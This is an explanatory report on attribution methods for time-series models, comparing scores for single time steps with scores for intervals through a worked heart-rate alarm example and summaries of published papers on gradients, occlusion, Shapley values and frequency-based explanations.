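# Explaining time-series models by intervals of time

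## Time-series models and the scores given to single time steps

A time series is a record of measurements in time order, such as a patient's heart rate hour by hour or the temperature at a weather station. A time-series model takes such a record and returns a class, a risk or a forecast. Many of these models are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why it classified a particular patient as high-risk. Attribution methods explain a prediction after it is made by giving each piece of the input a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed. The pieces are usually single measurements, but some methods score intervals, which are unbroken runs of time, because the evidence in a time series often lies in several consecutive measurements taken together. Nearly all the techniques these methods use come from scoring single measurements, so this report covers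 single measurements first.

### The input as a grid

The input is a grid $X$ with $T$ time steps and $D$ channels, where each channel is one variable measured over time. The value $x_{t,d}$ of channel $d$ at time step $t$ is a cell, the smallest piece of input that can have a score. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) treats a classifier as a function from the grid to a list of class probabilities. A forecaster maps the grid to a second grid of future values. Attribution explains a single number, so the analyst picks one output, written $f(X)$ below, such as the probability of the predicted class or the temperature six hours ahead.

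Real grids are large. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared attribution methods on public datasets, including one with 500 time steps on a single channel and another with 62 time steps on 144 channels, or 8,928 cells. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used 48-hour intensive-care stays with 135 clinical variables. At one time step per hour, each stay would have 6,480 cells, many of them empty because clinical measurements come at irregular times.

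In an invented example, a monitor records heart rate (beats per minute) and systolic blood pressure (mmHg) every hour for twelve hours, so $T = 12$, $D = 2$ and there are 24 cells.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 82 | 84 | 83 | 91 | 118 | 104 | 121 | 116 | 102 | 95 | 90 | 88 |
| Blood pressure | 124 | 122 | 123 | 120 | 114 | 117 | 111 | 113 | 118 | 120 | 121 | 122 |

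The model is an alarm that outputs 1 if at least three of the four heart-rate readings from hours 5 to 8 are above 110, and 0 otherwise. This patient's readings are above 110 at hours 5, 7 and 8 but not at hour 6, so the alarm fires with the minimum of three. Blood pressure does not affect the output. People want attributions for trained networks because nobody has a written rule like this for them.

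Most methods also need a replacement value, often called a baseline, for any cell they remove. Here the baseline is 80 for heart rate and 120 for blood pressure. The choice of baseline affects the scores more than one might expect.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_{t,d}$ measures how fast the output changes when one cell changes slightly. One backward pass through a neural network yields the gradient for every cell, so this score takes the least compute of any. Computing it requires a differentiable model and access to the model's internals.

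It also fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ alone raised the output to 1. The alarm's gradient is also zero in all 24 cells when the heart rate is 118 at hour 5, because one beat more or less doesn't change the output.

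Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way from a replacement grid $X'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(X) = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the cells move together from their replacement values to their real values. At each value of $\alpha$, the output's rate of change is the sum, over cells, of the gradient times that cell's rate of change. Integrating that sum gives the total change in output, so the scores add up to $f(X) - f(X')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by summing gradients at points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of it.

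The alarm jumps from 0 to 1 and has no usable gradient at the jump, so suppose a network has learned a smooth but very steep version of it. All heart rates start at 80 and move together towards their actual values. Hour 7 passes 110 after 73% of the way, hour 5 after 79% and hour 8 after 83%. The output climbs only at the third crossing, when hour 8 is the only cell whose movement affects it. Integrated gradients therefore gives hour 8 a score close to 1 and every other cell a score close to 0. A clinician would find it odd that the lowest of the three high readings gets nearly all the credit, but this follows from the definition. Sundararajan and colleagues noted the same behaviour for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where the smaller input gets all the credit.

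### Taking cells away

Occlusion needs no gradients. Replace one cell, run the model again, and record the drop:

$$\phi_{t,d} = f(X) - f(X \text{ with } x_{t,d} \text{ replaced by } x'_{t,d})$$

This requires one query for the original input and one per cell, 25 in the example, and it works on any model that returns outputs, including one available only through a company's interface. Replacing the reading at hour 5, 7 or 8 leaves two high readings and turns off the alarm, so each of these cells scores 1 and all the others score 0. The scores sum to 3, although the output can change by only 1, because the method tests each cell separately and doesn't divide the credit among them.

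A mask is a grid $M$ of numbers between 0 and 1 that covers many cells at the same time. In its simplest form, the masked input is $M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot X'$, where $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, so a 1 keeps the measurement and a 0 replaces it with the value in $X'$. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced Dynamask, which fits such a mask to each input and computes the replacements from neighbouring time steps on the same channel. Dynamask minimises the change in the prediction plus a penalty that pushes a chosen fraction $a$ of the mask's entries towards 1 and the rest towards 0, and the fitted mask is the attribution. Fitting requires gradients through the model, so someone who can only query the model can use occlusion but not a learned mask.

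*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) describes two possible goals for the mask, a preservation game and a deletion game. In preservation, the mask keeps as little data as possible while holding the prediction steady. In deletion, it hides as little as possible while bringing the prediction down. The two goals can give different answers. In the alarm example, preservation has to keep three cells, the heart rates at hours 5, 7 and 8, but deletion needs to hide only one of them. Any of the three will do, so it is arbitrary which one the fitted mask hides.

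### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. Here the players are the cells. Let $N$ be the set of all of them and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the cells in $S$ keep their measurements and all others take their replacement values. The Shapley value of cell $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

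The bracketed term is the change in output when cell $i$ is added to the set $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the cells in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the cells. So the value is the average effect of adding cell $i$, over all orderings.

Two players suffice to see it work. Keep hour 5 at its real 118 and hour 6 at 104, and let only the heart rates at hours 7 and 8 come and go. With neither present, one reading is high and $v = 0$. With either one alone, two are high and $v$ is still 0. With both, $v = 1$. Then

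$$\phi_7 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{7\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{7,8\}) - v(\{8\})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and by symmetry $\phi_8 = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Whichever cell arrives second switches the alarm on, and each arrives second half the time. With all 24 cells as players the same reasoning gives hours 5, 7 and 8 one third each and everything else zero.

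Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized the method as SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among explanations that add up scores for the inputs present, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the total matches the prediction, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof does not specify what a player should be. Kim and Park (2026) list existing time-series explainers in *GroupSegment-SHAP* that use cells, whole time steps or fixed windows of time as players.

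Each cell is either in or out of a set, so an exact calculation requires the output for $2^{T \times D}$ different grids. For the alarm that is about 16.8 million, and a shortcut was possible only because the rule was known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 inputs. One of the weather forecasters explained in *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) takes 24 hours of 14 channels, which gives $2^{336}$ sets, a number with 102 digits.

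Everyone therefore samples. Zhao and colleagues start from a fully replaced grid, restore the cells one at a time in random order and note how the output changes at each step. One order costs $T \times D + 1$ queries and yields one contribution for every cell. The average over many orders has no systematic error, and the scores add up exactly however few orders one draws, because the changes along any order sum to the whole difference between the empty and the full grid. They also run each order backwards. For the alarm, where three cells must all be present, that halves the variance of a high cell's score compared with two independent orders, from 1/9 to 1/18. (Their own $v$ is the forecaster's squared error with its sign reversed, so their scores explain accuracy and not the forecast itself.)

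Here are the scores for the four cells that the alarm depends on. The other 20 cells score zero under every method.

| Method | Hour 5 (118) | Hour 6 (104) | Hour 7 (121) | Hour 8 (116) | Needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients (steep smooth version) | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 | 20 to 300 gradient evaluations |
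| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 25 queries |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $2^{24}$ queries, or 25 per sampled order |

None of these rows contains a mistake. As Sarpong and Commey argue, when two methods make different comparisons, we may learn nothing about the model from their disagreement over a prediction.

### Reading a saliency map

A full grid of scores is a saliency map, which software usually draws as a heatmap with time on the horizontal axis and one row per channel. Some methods give signed scores, positive for cells that raise the output and negative for cells that lower it. Jang and colleagues point out that many methods designed for time series give only the size of each score, without the sign.

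*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* describes a typical display for intensive care, which includes a bar showing the patient's state over time, a heatmap of the measurements, and attribution heatmaps for individual time steps, such as steps 199 and 200 of one patient's record. When a model updates its prediction at every time step, each step has its own attribution heatmap.

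The Shapley map of the alarm has 24 squares, three of them coloured. To interpret it, a clinician has to find the row and hour of each coloured square, then check the measurements to learn that these readings were high, because a score shows that a cell counted but not whether its value was high or low. The clinician must then judge that the squares at hours 5, 7 and 8 belong to one episode despite the blank at hour 6. The map does not show the threshold of 110 or the three-out-of-four rule. The intensive-care grid has 6,480 squares to interpret in the same way. Crabbé and van der Schaar warned in 2021 that such maps quickly become overwhelming on long series, and Yeo and colleagues argue that clinicians think in patterns that last for some time and involve several variables.

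Missing measurements also make scores harder to interpret. *GARLIC* (2026) presents an intensive-care model that traces its learned weights back to each signal at each time step. The model fills gaps with a blend of earlier measurements, so a score for an hour when nobody took a reading has no clear meaning.

### Faithfulness and readability

One of the two things people want from such a map is faithfulness, which measures how well the explanation matches what the model actually relies on. An explanation is usually considered faithful if changing the high-scored cells changes the output more than changing the low-scored ones. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this condition necessary but insufficient, since an explanation can meet it while misrepresenting how the model reaches its output.

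A faithful map shows what the model relies on, which may differ from what matters medically. In the example, blood pressure dips to 111 at hour 7, just as the heart rate peaks. A map that highlighted the dip might seem physiologically sound to a doctor, but it would be unfaithful because the alarm never uses blood pressure. If a network has learned to depend on something medically absurd, a faithful map has to show that dependence.

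The readability of an explanation is how quickly and correctly a person can understand it. Researchers often measure something they can compute instead. *XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) uses complexity, defined as $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is cell $i$'s share of the total score. Complexity is zero when one cell holds the whole score and grows as the scores spread out. By this measure, the integrated-gradients map of the alarm (complexity near 0) is more readable than the Shapley map ($\ln 3$, or about 1.1). But complexity is at best a rough proxy for readability, because a reader of the simpler map could easily conclude, wrongly, that hour 8 alone set off the alarm.

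The two demands can conflict. Höllig and colleagues illustrate this with two heatmaps of one series, a cluttered one from gradients and a sparse one from a simple model fitted to imitate the classifier. The sparse map is easier to read, but it matches the classifier less well and misses the stretch containing the informative signal, so they prefer the cluttered one. The same conflict arises when an interval is used in the running example. "Heart rate, hours 5 to 8" is one item instead of the Shapley map's three, and it is close to how a nurse would put it, but it also includes the reading of 104 at hour 6, which did not contribute to the alarm.

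## What is lost when each time step is scored separately

The argument against separate scores has three steps:

1. The patterns that a time-series model relies on usually stretch over many time steps.
2. A separate score describes the contribution of a single time step.
3. A list of separate scores therefore omits how the time steps work together.

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the claim about patterns with an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. A cardiologist reads each beat as a sequence of named waves, and recognises a thickened left ventricle mainly from the voltage of the QRS complex, the sharp spike in the middle of the beat. Knowing that sample 137 was important would not help the cardiologist much. A saliency map scores positions as well as values, so it can give different scores to two samples of equal height that lie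 in different waves. *GRAIL* therefore goes too far in concluding that a step-by-step view cannot separate two such samples, but the map does not connect either sample to the wave around it.

Four readings can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and a model can return a different output for each. Four scores, one per reading, cannot encode all 16 outputs unless the model is simple. The scores lose nothing if each reading adds a fixed amount to the output regardless of the others, so the loss depends on how far the model is from additive.

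### Four high readings

The heart-rate alarm fires when at least three of the four readings from hours 5 to 8 are above 110. If the reading at hour 6 changes from 104 to 115, all four are high. Removing any one of them still leaves three, so the alarm stays on and occlusion gives every reading a score of 0, even though removing all four turns the alarm off. When only three readings were high, each of those three scored 1, so the extra high reading strengthened the evidence for the alarm but reduced their scores to 0.

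Shapley values work better. If the four high readings are added in random order, the alarm switches on at the third. Each reading is equally likely to be third, so each scores 0.25. But the four readings also score 0.25 each in a model that adds 0.25 to its output for every high reading. The table compares these two models with two more rules for the same four hours.

| Rule | Output with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 high readings left | Occlusion score of each reading | Shapley value of each reading | Score of the whole interval |
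|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reading is high | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| At least three are high (the alarm) | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| All four are high | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.25 for each high reading | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The Shapley column is the same for every rule, because the four readings are interchangeable in each rule and their scores must add up to 1. Occlusion distinguishes some of the rules, but it gives zeros both for the alarm's rule and for the rule that requires only one high reading. A nurse who suspects that the sensor slipped at hour 7 needs to know which rule the alarm uses. Without that high reading, the alert would still sound under the alarm's rule but not under the rule that requires all four readings to be high, and the Shapley values are the same in both cases.

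The last column is the change in output when all four readings are removed at once. It is 1 for every rule, so a single score for the interval doesn't reveal the rule either. The score does measure the combined effect of the readings. It doesn't fall to zero when the readings are redundant, and it doesn't depend on how often the monitor takes a reading. If the monitor recorded every half hour and the alarm required six high readings out of eight, each Shapley value would halve to 0.125 and the interval would still score 1. Learning the rule would require removing parts of the interval and recording the outputs, which would reconstruct the second column.

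### Don't Shapley values already include interactions?

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they were designed for inputs that work together. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) makes this case with a film review that a model classifies as negative: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." Scoring each word by what it does alone would ignore that "not" reverses "heartwarming". Computing Shapley values involves adding each word to many sets of other words, so the reversal affects the scores.

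This is true, and it is why the Shapley values of the four readings are 0.25 and not 0. But the interactions are averaged into the scores and can't be recovered from them. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) treats the calculation as a projection that keeps the additive part of a model's behaviour and drops the rest. It computes a residual from the dropped part and proposes it as a warning against reading too much into the scores. For the alarm, the additive part adds 0.25 for each high reading, so it returns 0.5 when two high readings are left, although the alarm itself returns 0.

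The usual next step is to score pairs. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) does this for language models, on the ground that Shapley values do not account for interacting effects when inputs combine non-linearly. For readings $i$ and $j$, and a set $S$ of other readings already present, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

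The interaction between two readings, given a set $S$ of other readings, is positive when the two together add more than the sum of what each adds alone, and negative when one makes the other redundant. The Shapley interaction index averages this interaction over the sets $S$, giving equal total weight to each possible size of $S$.

For the alarm, if neither of the other two readings is present, adding the pair gives only two high readings, the alarm stays off, and $\Delta = 0$. If one other reading is present, the pair completes the required three and neither member could do so alone, so $\Delta = 1$. If both others are present, either member is enough, so $\Delta = -1$. The average is 0, the same index as for the additive model, in which readings never interact. The index does distinguish the other two rules from the additive model, since it is $+1/3$ for "all four" and $-1/3$ for "any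 one".

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) proves a similar result for three coin flips and a model that returns 1 when an odd number of them are heads. Knowing one or two of the flips leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so only all three together give any information about it. One family of interaction indices gives every pair a score of 0. Another, which includes the Shapley interaction index, gives pairs scores of $+1/4$ or $-1/4$, as if they carried information. The paper acknowledges that this theorem is about one minimal example and does not cover every model.

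Their alternative gives each input three numbers instead of one. Uniqueness is the smallest gain the input brings in any context, redundancy is its gain on its own minus that minimum, and synergy is its largest gain minus its gain on its own. They measure gains using the model's error. If gains are measured directly on the output instead, each high reading gets uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1 under the alarm's rule, and 0.25, 0 and 0 in the additive model. The three numbers therefore distinguish these two models, which Shapley values do not. They don't distinguish the alarm from the all-four rule, which also gets 0, 0 and 1.

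### Shrinking the whole series at once

Integrated gradients has its own problem with relations between time steps. Jang and colleagues point out that with a replacement value of zero, the usual choice for time series, every input along the path is the original series multiplied by a single factor. The peaks stay in place and keep their proportions, so the method never tests how the output changes when the temporal relations break. Many of these scaled-down series are also unlike anything in the training data. A tenth of the way along the path, the four readings in the example lie between 11 and 13 beats per minute.

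With four high readings and the smooth but steep version of the alarm, nearly all the credit still goes to hour 8, the third reading to cross 110 as the series grows from zero. But the alarm stays on when hour 8 is removed. The scores don't reflect this because no point on the path combines a normal reading at hour 8 with high readings at the other three hours.

In practice the flaw may matter less than the example suggests. Jang and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scored cells one at a time from intensive-care records and added up the changes in a model's mortality prediction. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.342, and their remedy, which holds randomly chosen stretches at their real values while the rest shrinks, scored 0.366, with a spread of 0.021 for each. Three recent competing methods scored 0.204 or less.

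Some researchers disagree that an explanation should test broken relations at all. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* considers a series of two steps in which the second is always a fixed multiple of the first, $x_2 = \delta x_1$. One model returns $\beta x_2$, and another returns $\beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$. The added term is always zero on real data, so both models give the same output there. The paper requires a score of zero for $x_1$ in both. Four gradient methods, including integrated gradients, gave $x_1$ a score between 0.20 and 0.25 in the second model, and four perturbation methods also gave it a score above zero.

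The paper counts these scores as errors. An engineer worried about sensor faults might call them correct, because the second model would react to $x_1$ if the two steps differed. Which view is right depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover only the data the model normally receives or also the inputs it would receive in a malfunction.

Another test in the same paper is less open to dispute. The second step follows the first with some noise, and a method must distinguish a model that uses only the second step from one that uses both. KernelSHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, correctly gave the first step 0.00 when the model used only the second step and 0.42 when it used both. ShapTime, a variant for time series, gave it 1.27 and 1.60. So separate scores can sometimes distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through a later step, and the paper attributes the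 problem to how methods compute their scores, not to the format of one number per cell.

### What an interval restores

"How the time steps work together" covers several different things, and an interval helps with some more than others.

| Structure | Example | What scoring an interval restores |
|---|---|---|
| Joint effect | Three of four readings must be high | The total effect, but not the rule |
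| Order | Heart rate rises before blood pressure falls | The sequence stays visible, but the score is silent on whether it mattered |
| Shape | A QRS complex that is too wide | The wave stays whole, but width and height share one score |
| Spacing | Irregular gaps between heartbeats | The gaps, if the interval covers several beats |
| Frequency | Four cycles per second instead of one | At most, where the oscillation occurs |
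| Slow trend | Pressure that drifts over a hundred engine cycles | Nothing, unless the interval is the whole series |

*On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) observes that swapping rows or columns of pixels can change what an image means, whereas in a time series only swaps along the time axis can do so, since the channels can be listed in any order. One way to test whether a model uses the order of the readings in an interval is to shuffle them and run the model again. Shuffling doesn't change the alarm's output, because its rule only counts readings. An ordinary interval score can't separate the effect of order from the effect of the values, because it comes from removing the readings, which removes both.

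Menadjiev and colleagues account for shape by adding named features to each region, such as the height of the R peak and the width of the QRS complex, and scoring those features. This does more than the interval alone can, but someone has to decide in advance which features a wave has.

Scoring intervals separately can lose information, just as scoring time steps separately does. In atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, the time between beats varies irregularly. If each beat is its own interval, the gaps between beats belong to no interval, and the list of scores omits how the intervals work together. Merging several beats into one interval includes the gaps but makes the explanation coarser. Kim and Park make the same criticism about channels, since evidence that involves several variables ends up scattered over many cells.

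### Evidence with no place in time

Frequencies and trends are harder to show with scores for separate time steps, because they are spread evenly across the series. Rezaei and Liu (2024) note in *Explanation Space* that a user can't easily see a dominant frequency in a plot over time, however well the method scores each time step.

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a small classifier by hand so that they would know exactly how it worked. It separates cosine waves near 1 Hz from cosine waves near 4 Hz. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz, another passes those above, and the network averages each filter's output. Integrated gradients applied to individual time steps highlighted points at regular intervals along the wave, from which a reader could hardly guess the mechanism. The same method applied to frequencies highlighted 1 Hz for one class and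 4 Hz for the other.

To get that second map, they describe the series by new coordinates $z = T(x)$, such as the strengths of its frequencies, and integrate the gradients with respect to those. For a transform whose coordinates are real numbers the formula is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z) = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{z' + \alpha(z - z')}\, d\alpha$$

where $T^{-1}$ turns the coordinates back into a series the model can read. They extend the formula to complex numbers for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Since that transform is linear, the straight path from the replacement series to the input passes through the same signals in either description. The two maps divide the same change in output, once among moments and once among frequencies.

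Known mechanisms of this kind are rare, but experiments with simulated labels support the same conclusion. In ten experiments, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023) made the class depend on a short local pattern in four cases and on the frequency, phase or amplitude of a wave in the other six. A convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the series, reached about 96% accuracy or better on those six, so it had learned to tell the classes apart. But the saliency maps were uninformative when the class didn't depend on a local pattern. The paper recommends treating an unreadable heatmap as a sign that the evidence may not be local, and comparing the series with a similar one from the other class.

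Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Time is Not Enough*, designed a case in which intervals fail. Series in the first class oscillate slowly in the first 16 time steps and fast in the last 16, and series in the second class do the reverse. Any correct explanation that uses only time has to highlight the same two stretches for both classes, so it can't show what distinguishes them. Their method, SpectralX, cuts the series into overlapping windows and breaks each window down into frequencies. It then removes some combinations of window and frequency, converts the result back into a series and records how the classifier's output changes. The explanation is a frequency band paired with a stretch of time.

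On nine public datasets, time-frequency pieces had only a small advantage over intervals. Chung and colleagues removed the top-ranked 16-step interval or time-frequency piece and measured the average drop in the probability of the class. For their best method, the drop was 0.147 with intervals and 0.154 with time-frequency pieces, and the spread across classifiers was 0.04 and 0.08 respectively. With KernelSHAP, intervals did slightly better, at 0.131 against 0.128. Chung and colleagues argue that the comparison favours intervals, because deleting an interval erases everything in it while deleting a frequency band leaves the rest of the signal in place. A similar drop from a smaller deletion does suggest a more precise explanation.

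The two versions differed more clearly in their stability under noise. Of the eight top-ranked pieces, 57% stayed the same in the time-only version and 72% in the time-frequency version. But the noise was added to the raw signal in one case and to the strengths of the frequencies in the other, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Trends call for another set of pieces. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, split a series $y$ into six components that people have words for:

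$$y = \text{trend} + \text{bias} + \text{scale} \times (\text{low frequency} + \text{variance} \times \text{high frequency})$$

Trend is a straight line fitted to the series, bias is its average level, scale is its largest swing, and variance describes how the size of the fast fluctuations changes over time. These components are the players in a Shapley calculation. To remove one, C-SHAP replaces it with the same component from a training series, reassembles the signal and runs the model. Six components have only 64 combinations, so sampling is unnecessary.

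One test used a network that predicts how many more cycles a simulated jet engine will last from 100 cycles of pressure readings. Scoring the series by component identified trend as the most important. KernelSHAP on single time steps spread importance over the whole series and didn't show that the model was following a slope. Scoring intervals wouldn't help here, because each quarter of the series contains about a quarter of the rise.

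The result depends on the list of components, though. The model recognises standing, walking, sitting and lying from three-second recordings by an accelerometer above the knee. With the six-part list, scale was the most important component of one sample. A standard wavelet decomposition, which sorts the signal by level of detail, has no scale component, and its smoothest part received most of the credit for the same sample. Jutte and colleagues judged these explanations by whether they made sense and did not report a numerical test of faithfulness.

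### The 2020 benchmark and its remedy

Papers that argue against single-step scores often cite *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020). Its 70 synthetic datasets combine seven kinds of random process with ten layouts of informative cells. Each sample is a grid of 50 time steps by 50 channels, and the informative cells have 1 added to them in one class and 1 subtracted in the other. The layouts include a box in the middle, a box that moves from sample to sample, a few time steps, and a few channels. In two of the layouts, however, the class depends on where the informative cells are and not on their values.

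They trained four kinds of network on these data: two versions of the LSTM, which processes a series step by step, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They compared ten saliency methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, and reported results only for networks with over 95% accuracy. Because they had generated the data, they could replace high-scored cells with fresh draws from the original distribution to avoid feeding the networks unnatural inputs. They could also measure how much of the saliency fell on informative cells (precision) and how much of the informative signal the methods found (recall).

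Most combinations of network and method did badly, many about as badly as random scores. Typically, a method found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every channel in them. When Ismail and colleagues presented the same grids as images to an ordinary convolutional network, or flattened them into a single channel, the saliency maps became accurate again. They concluded that saliency methods fail to distinguish time from channel when a grid has both, but did not establish the mathematical reason.

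Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), works on top of any saliency method $R$. It first sets all channels at time step $t$ to zero, recomputes the saliency map and adds up the changes:

$$\Delta_t^{\text{time}} = \sum_{s,d}\big|R_{s,d}(X) - R_{s,d}(\bar X^{(t)})\big|$$

Here $\bar X^{(t)}$ is the grid with step $t$ blanked out. At steps where this total exceeds a threshold, TSR blanks out one channel at a time and computes the same kind of total. A cell's final score is the product of the two totals. With a temporal convolutional network and plain gradients, TSR raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for the fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 for the moving one. Explaining one 50-by-50 grid can require up to 2,550 extra saliency maps. A variant that treats time steps and channels independently needs 100.

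Later work has not restored confidence in saliency maps for time series. *Don't get me wrong*, a 2025 journal paper, tested nine methods and found that they often gave conflicting explanations. In October 2026, *TempShap* still cited the confusion of time with channel as a reason to distrust saliency, although its own method scored cells with Shapley values.

However, the benchmark is weaker evidence for intervals than its reputation suggests. The methods failed at picking channels but picked time steps fairly well. In most of the layouts, each informative cell carries the same shift, so scoring steps separately loses no shape or order. TSR doesn't combine time steps either. It measures how blanking out one step changes the scores of all the others, which reflects how steps depend on each other, but then it adds those changes into one number. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026)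 makes a similar criticism, that adding up scores at individual time points may hide dependencies within a stretch.

### Sharp events

Sometimes the evidence is in a single time step. If a faulty sensor reports a heart rate of 190 for one hour and a model reacts to it, a score for that reading identifies it as the cause, while a score for a four-hour interval doesn't distinguish it from the other three readings. Hahn and colleagues concede that explanations by intervals may miss short but critical variations.

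More is lost when software turns interval scores back into a map. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) recommends dividing an interval's Shapley value equally among its time steps so that methods can be compared on equal terms. This keeps the total correct, but for the patient whose reading at hour 6 was only 104, it gives hour 6 a score of 0.25, the same as each of the three high readings. Hour 6 had correctly scored 0 when Shapley values were computed for single cells.

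This is a good reason to keep single-step scores for spikes, dropouts and other brief events, but it applies to fewer events than it first appears to, because an event that looks like a point on a plot can cover many samples. A normal QRS complex lasts about a tenth of a second, which is 50 time steps at 500 samples per second. Menadjiev and colleagues score the complex as one region, then divide that score among its steps in proportion to their occlusion scores, so the peak gets most of it.

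## Adding up scores afterwards and scoring an interval as one unit

An interval such as "heart rate, hours 5 to 8" can be scored in two ways. Summing afterwards means scoring every cell and then adding up the scores of the cells inside the interval. Grouping beforehand means treating the interval as one piece of input, so that every query to the model contains either the whole interval or none of it. The two methods often give different scores, and you can't tell from a score alone which method produced it.

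### The same interval with two scores

Suppose a second alarm uses heart rates $a$ and $b$, taken at two neighbouring hours, and a blood pressure $c$. The alarm fires if $c$ is low and at least one of $a$ and $b$ is high. For one patient, $c$ is low and $a$ and $b$ are both high, so $a$ and $b$ are redundant. The replacement values are normal for all three readings.

The readings can arrive in six orders:

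| Order of arrival | Reading that switches the alarm on | Are $a$ and $b$ next to each other? |
|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | $c$ | Yes |
| $b, a, c$ | $c$ | Yes |
| $c, a, b$ | $a$ | Yes |
| $c, b, a$ | $b$ | Yes |
| $a, c, b$ | $c$ | No |
| $b, c, a$ | $c$ | No |

The reading $c$ switches the alarm on in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3, while $a$ and $b$ get 1/6 each. Adding up the scores of $a$ and $b$ afterwards gives the interval $\{a,b\}$ a score of 1/3. If $\{a,b\}$ is instead scored as a single player, only two orders remain. Whichever of the interval and $c$ is added second switches the alarm on, so each gets 1/2.

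The difference comes from the last two rows of the table, where $c$ arrives between $a$ and $b$ and gets the credit. Those orders can't occur when $a$ and $b$ must arrive together. The gap is wider with occlusion, where the redundant readings $a$ and $b$ score 0 each but the interval scores 1.

The sum can also be larger than the interval's score as one player. If the alarm needs all three readings, each gets a Shapley value of 1/3. The values of the interval's two readings then add up to 2/3, but the interval as one player still gets 1/2.

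*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) defines the grouped score in general, using the ordinary Shapley formula with groups of inputs as the players. It proves that a group's value equals the sum of its members' Shapley values under two conditions: the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. The proof needs independence because the method replaces missing inputs with averages that depend on the known ones, so one group can carry information about another. With fixed replacement values, as in the alarm examples, the first condition is enough.

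The heart-rate alarm for hours 5 to 8 meets that condition if one interval covers all four hours, since nothing outside the interval affects the output. Both calculations then give 1. Placing a boundary between hours 6 and 7 breaks the condition. For the patient whose only low reading is at hour 6, summing gives 1/3 to hours 5 and 6 and 2/3 to hours 7 and 8. Grouping gives 1/2 to each interval, because the alarm requires both.

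The number of time steps in an interval also affects the sum. Suppose the monitor takes $n$ heart-rate readings instead of two, and any one of them together with $c$ triggers the alarm. Reading $c$ then gets the credit unless it is added first, so its value is $n/(n+1)$ and the heart-rate interval sums to $1/(n+1)$. With nine readings the interval's share falls to 1/10, although it contains the same episode. If the alarm requires all $n$ readings as well as $c$, the share rises to $n/(n+1)$. The interval gets 1/2 in both cases when it is scored as one player, for any $n$.

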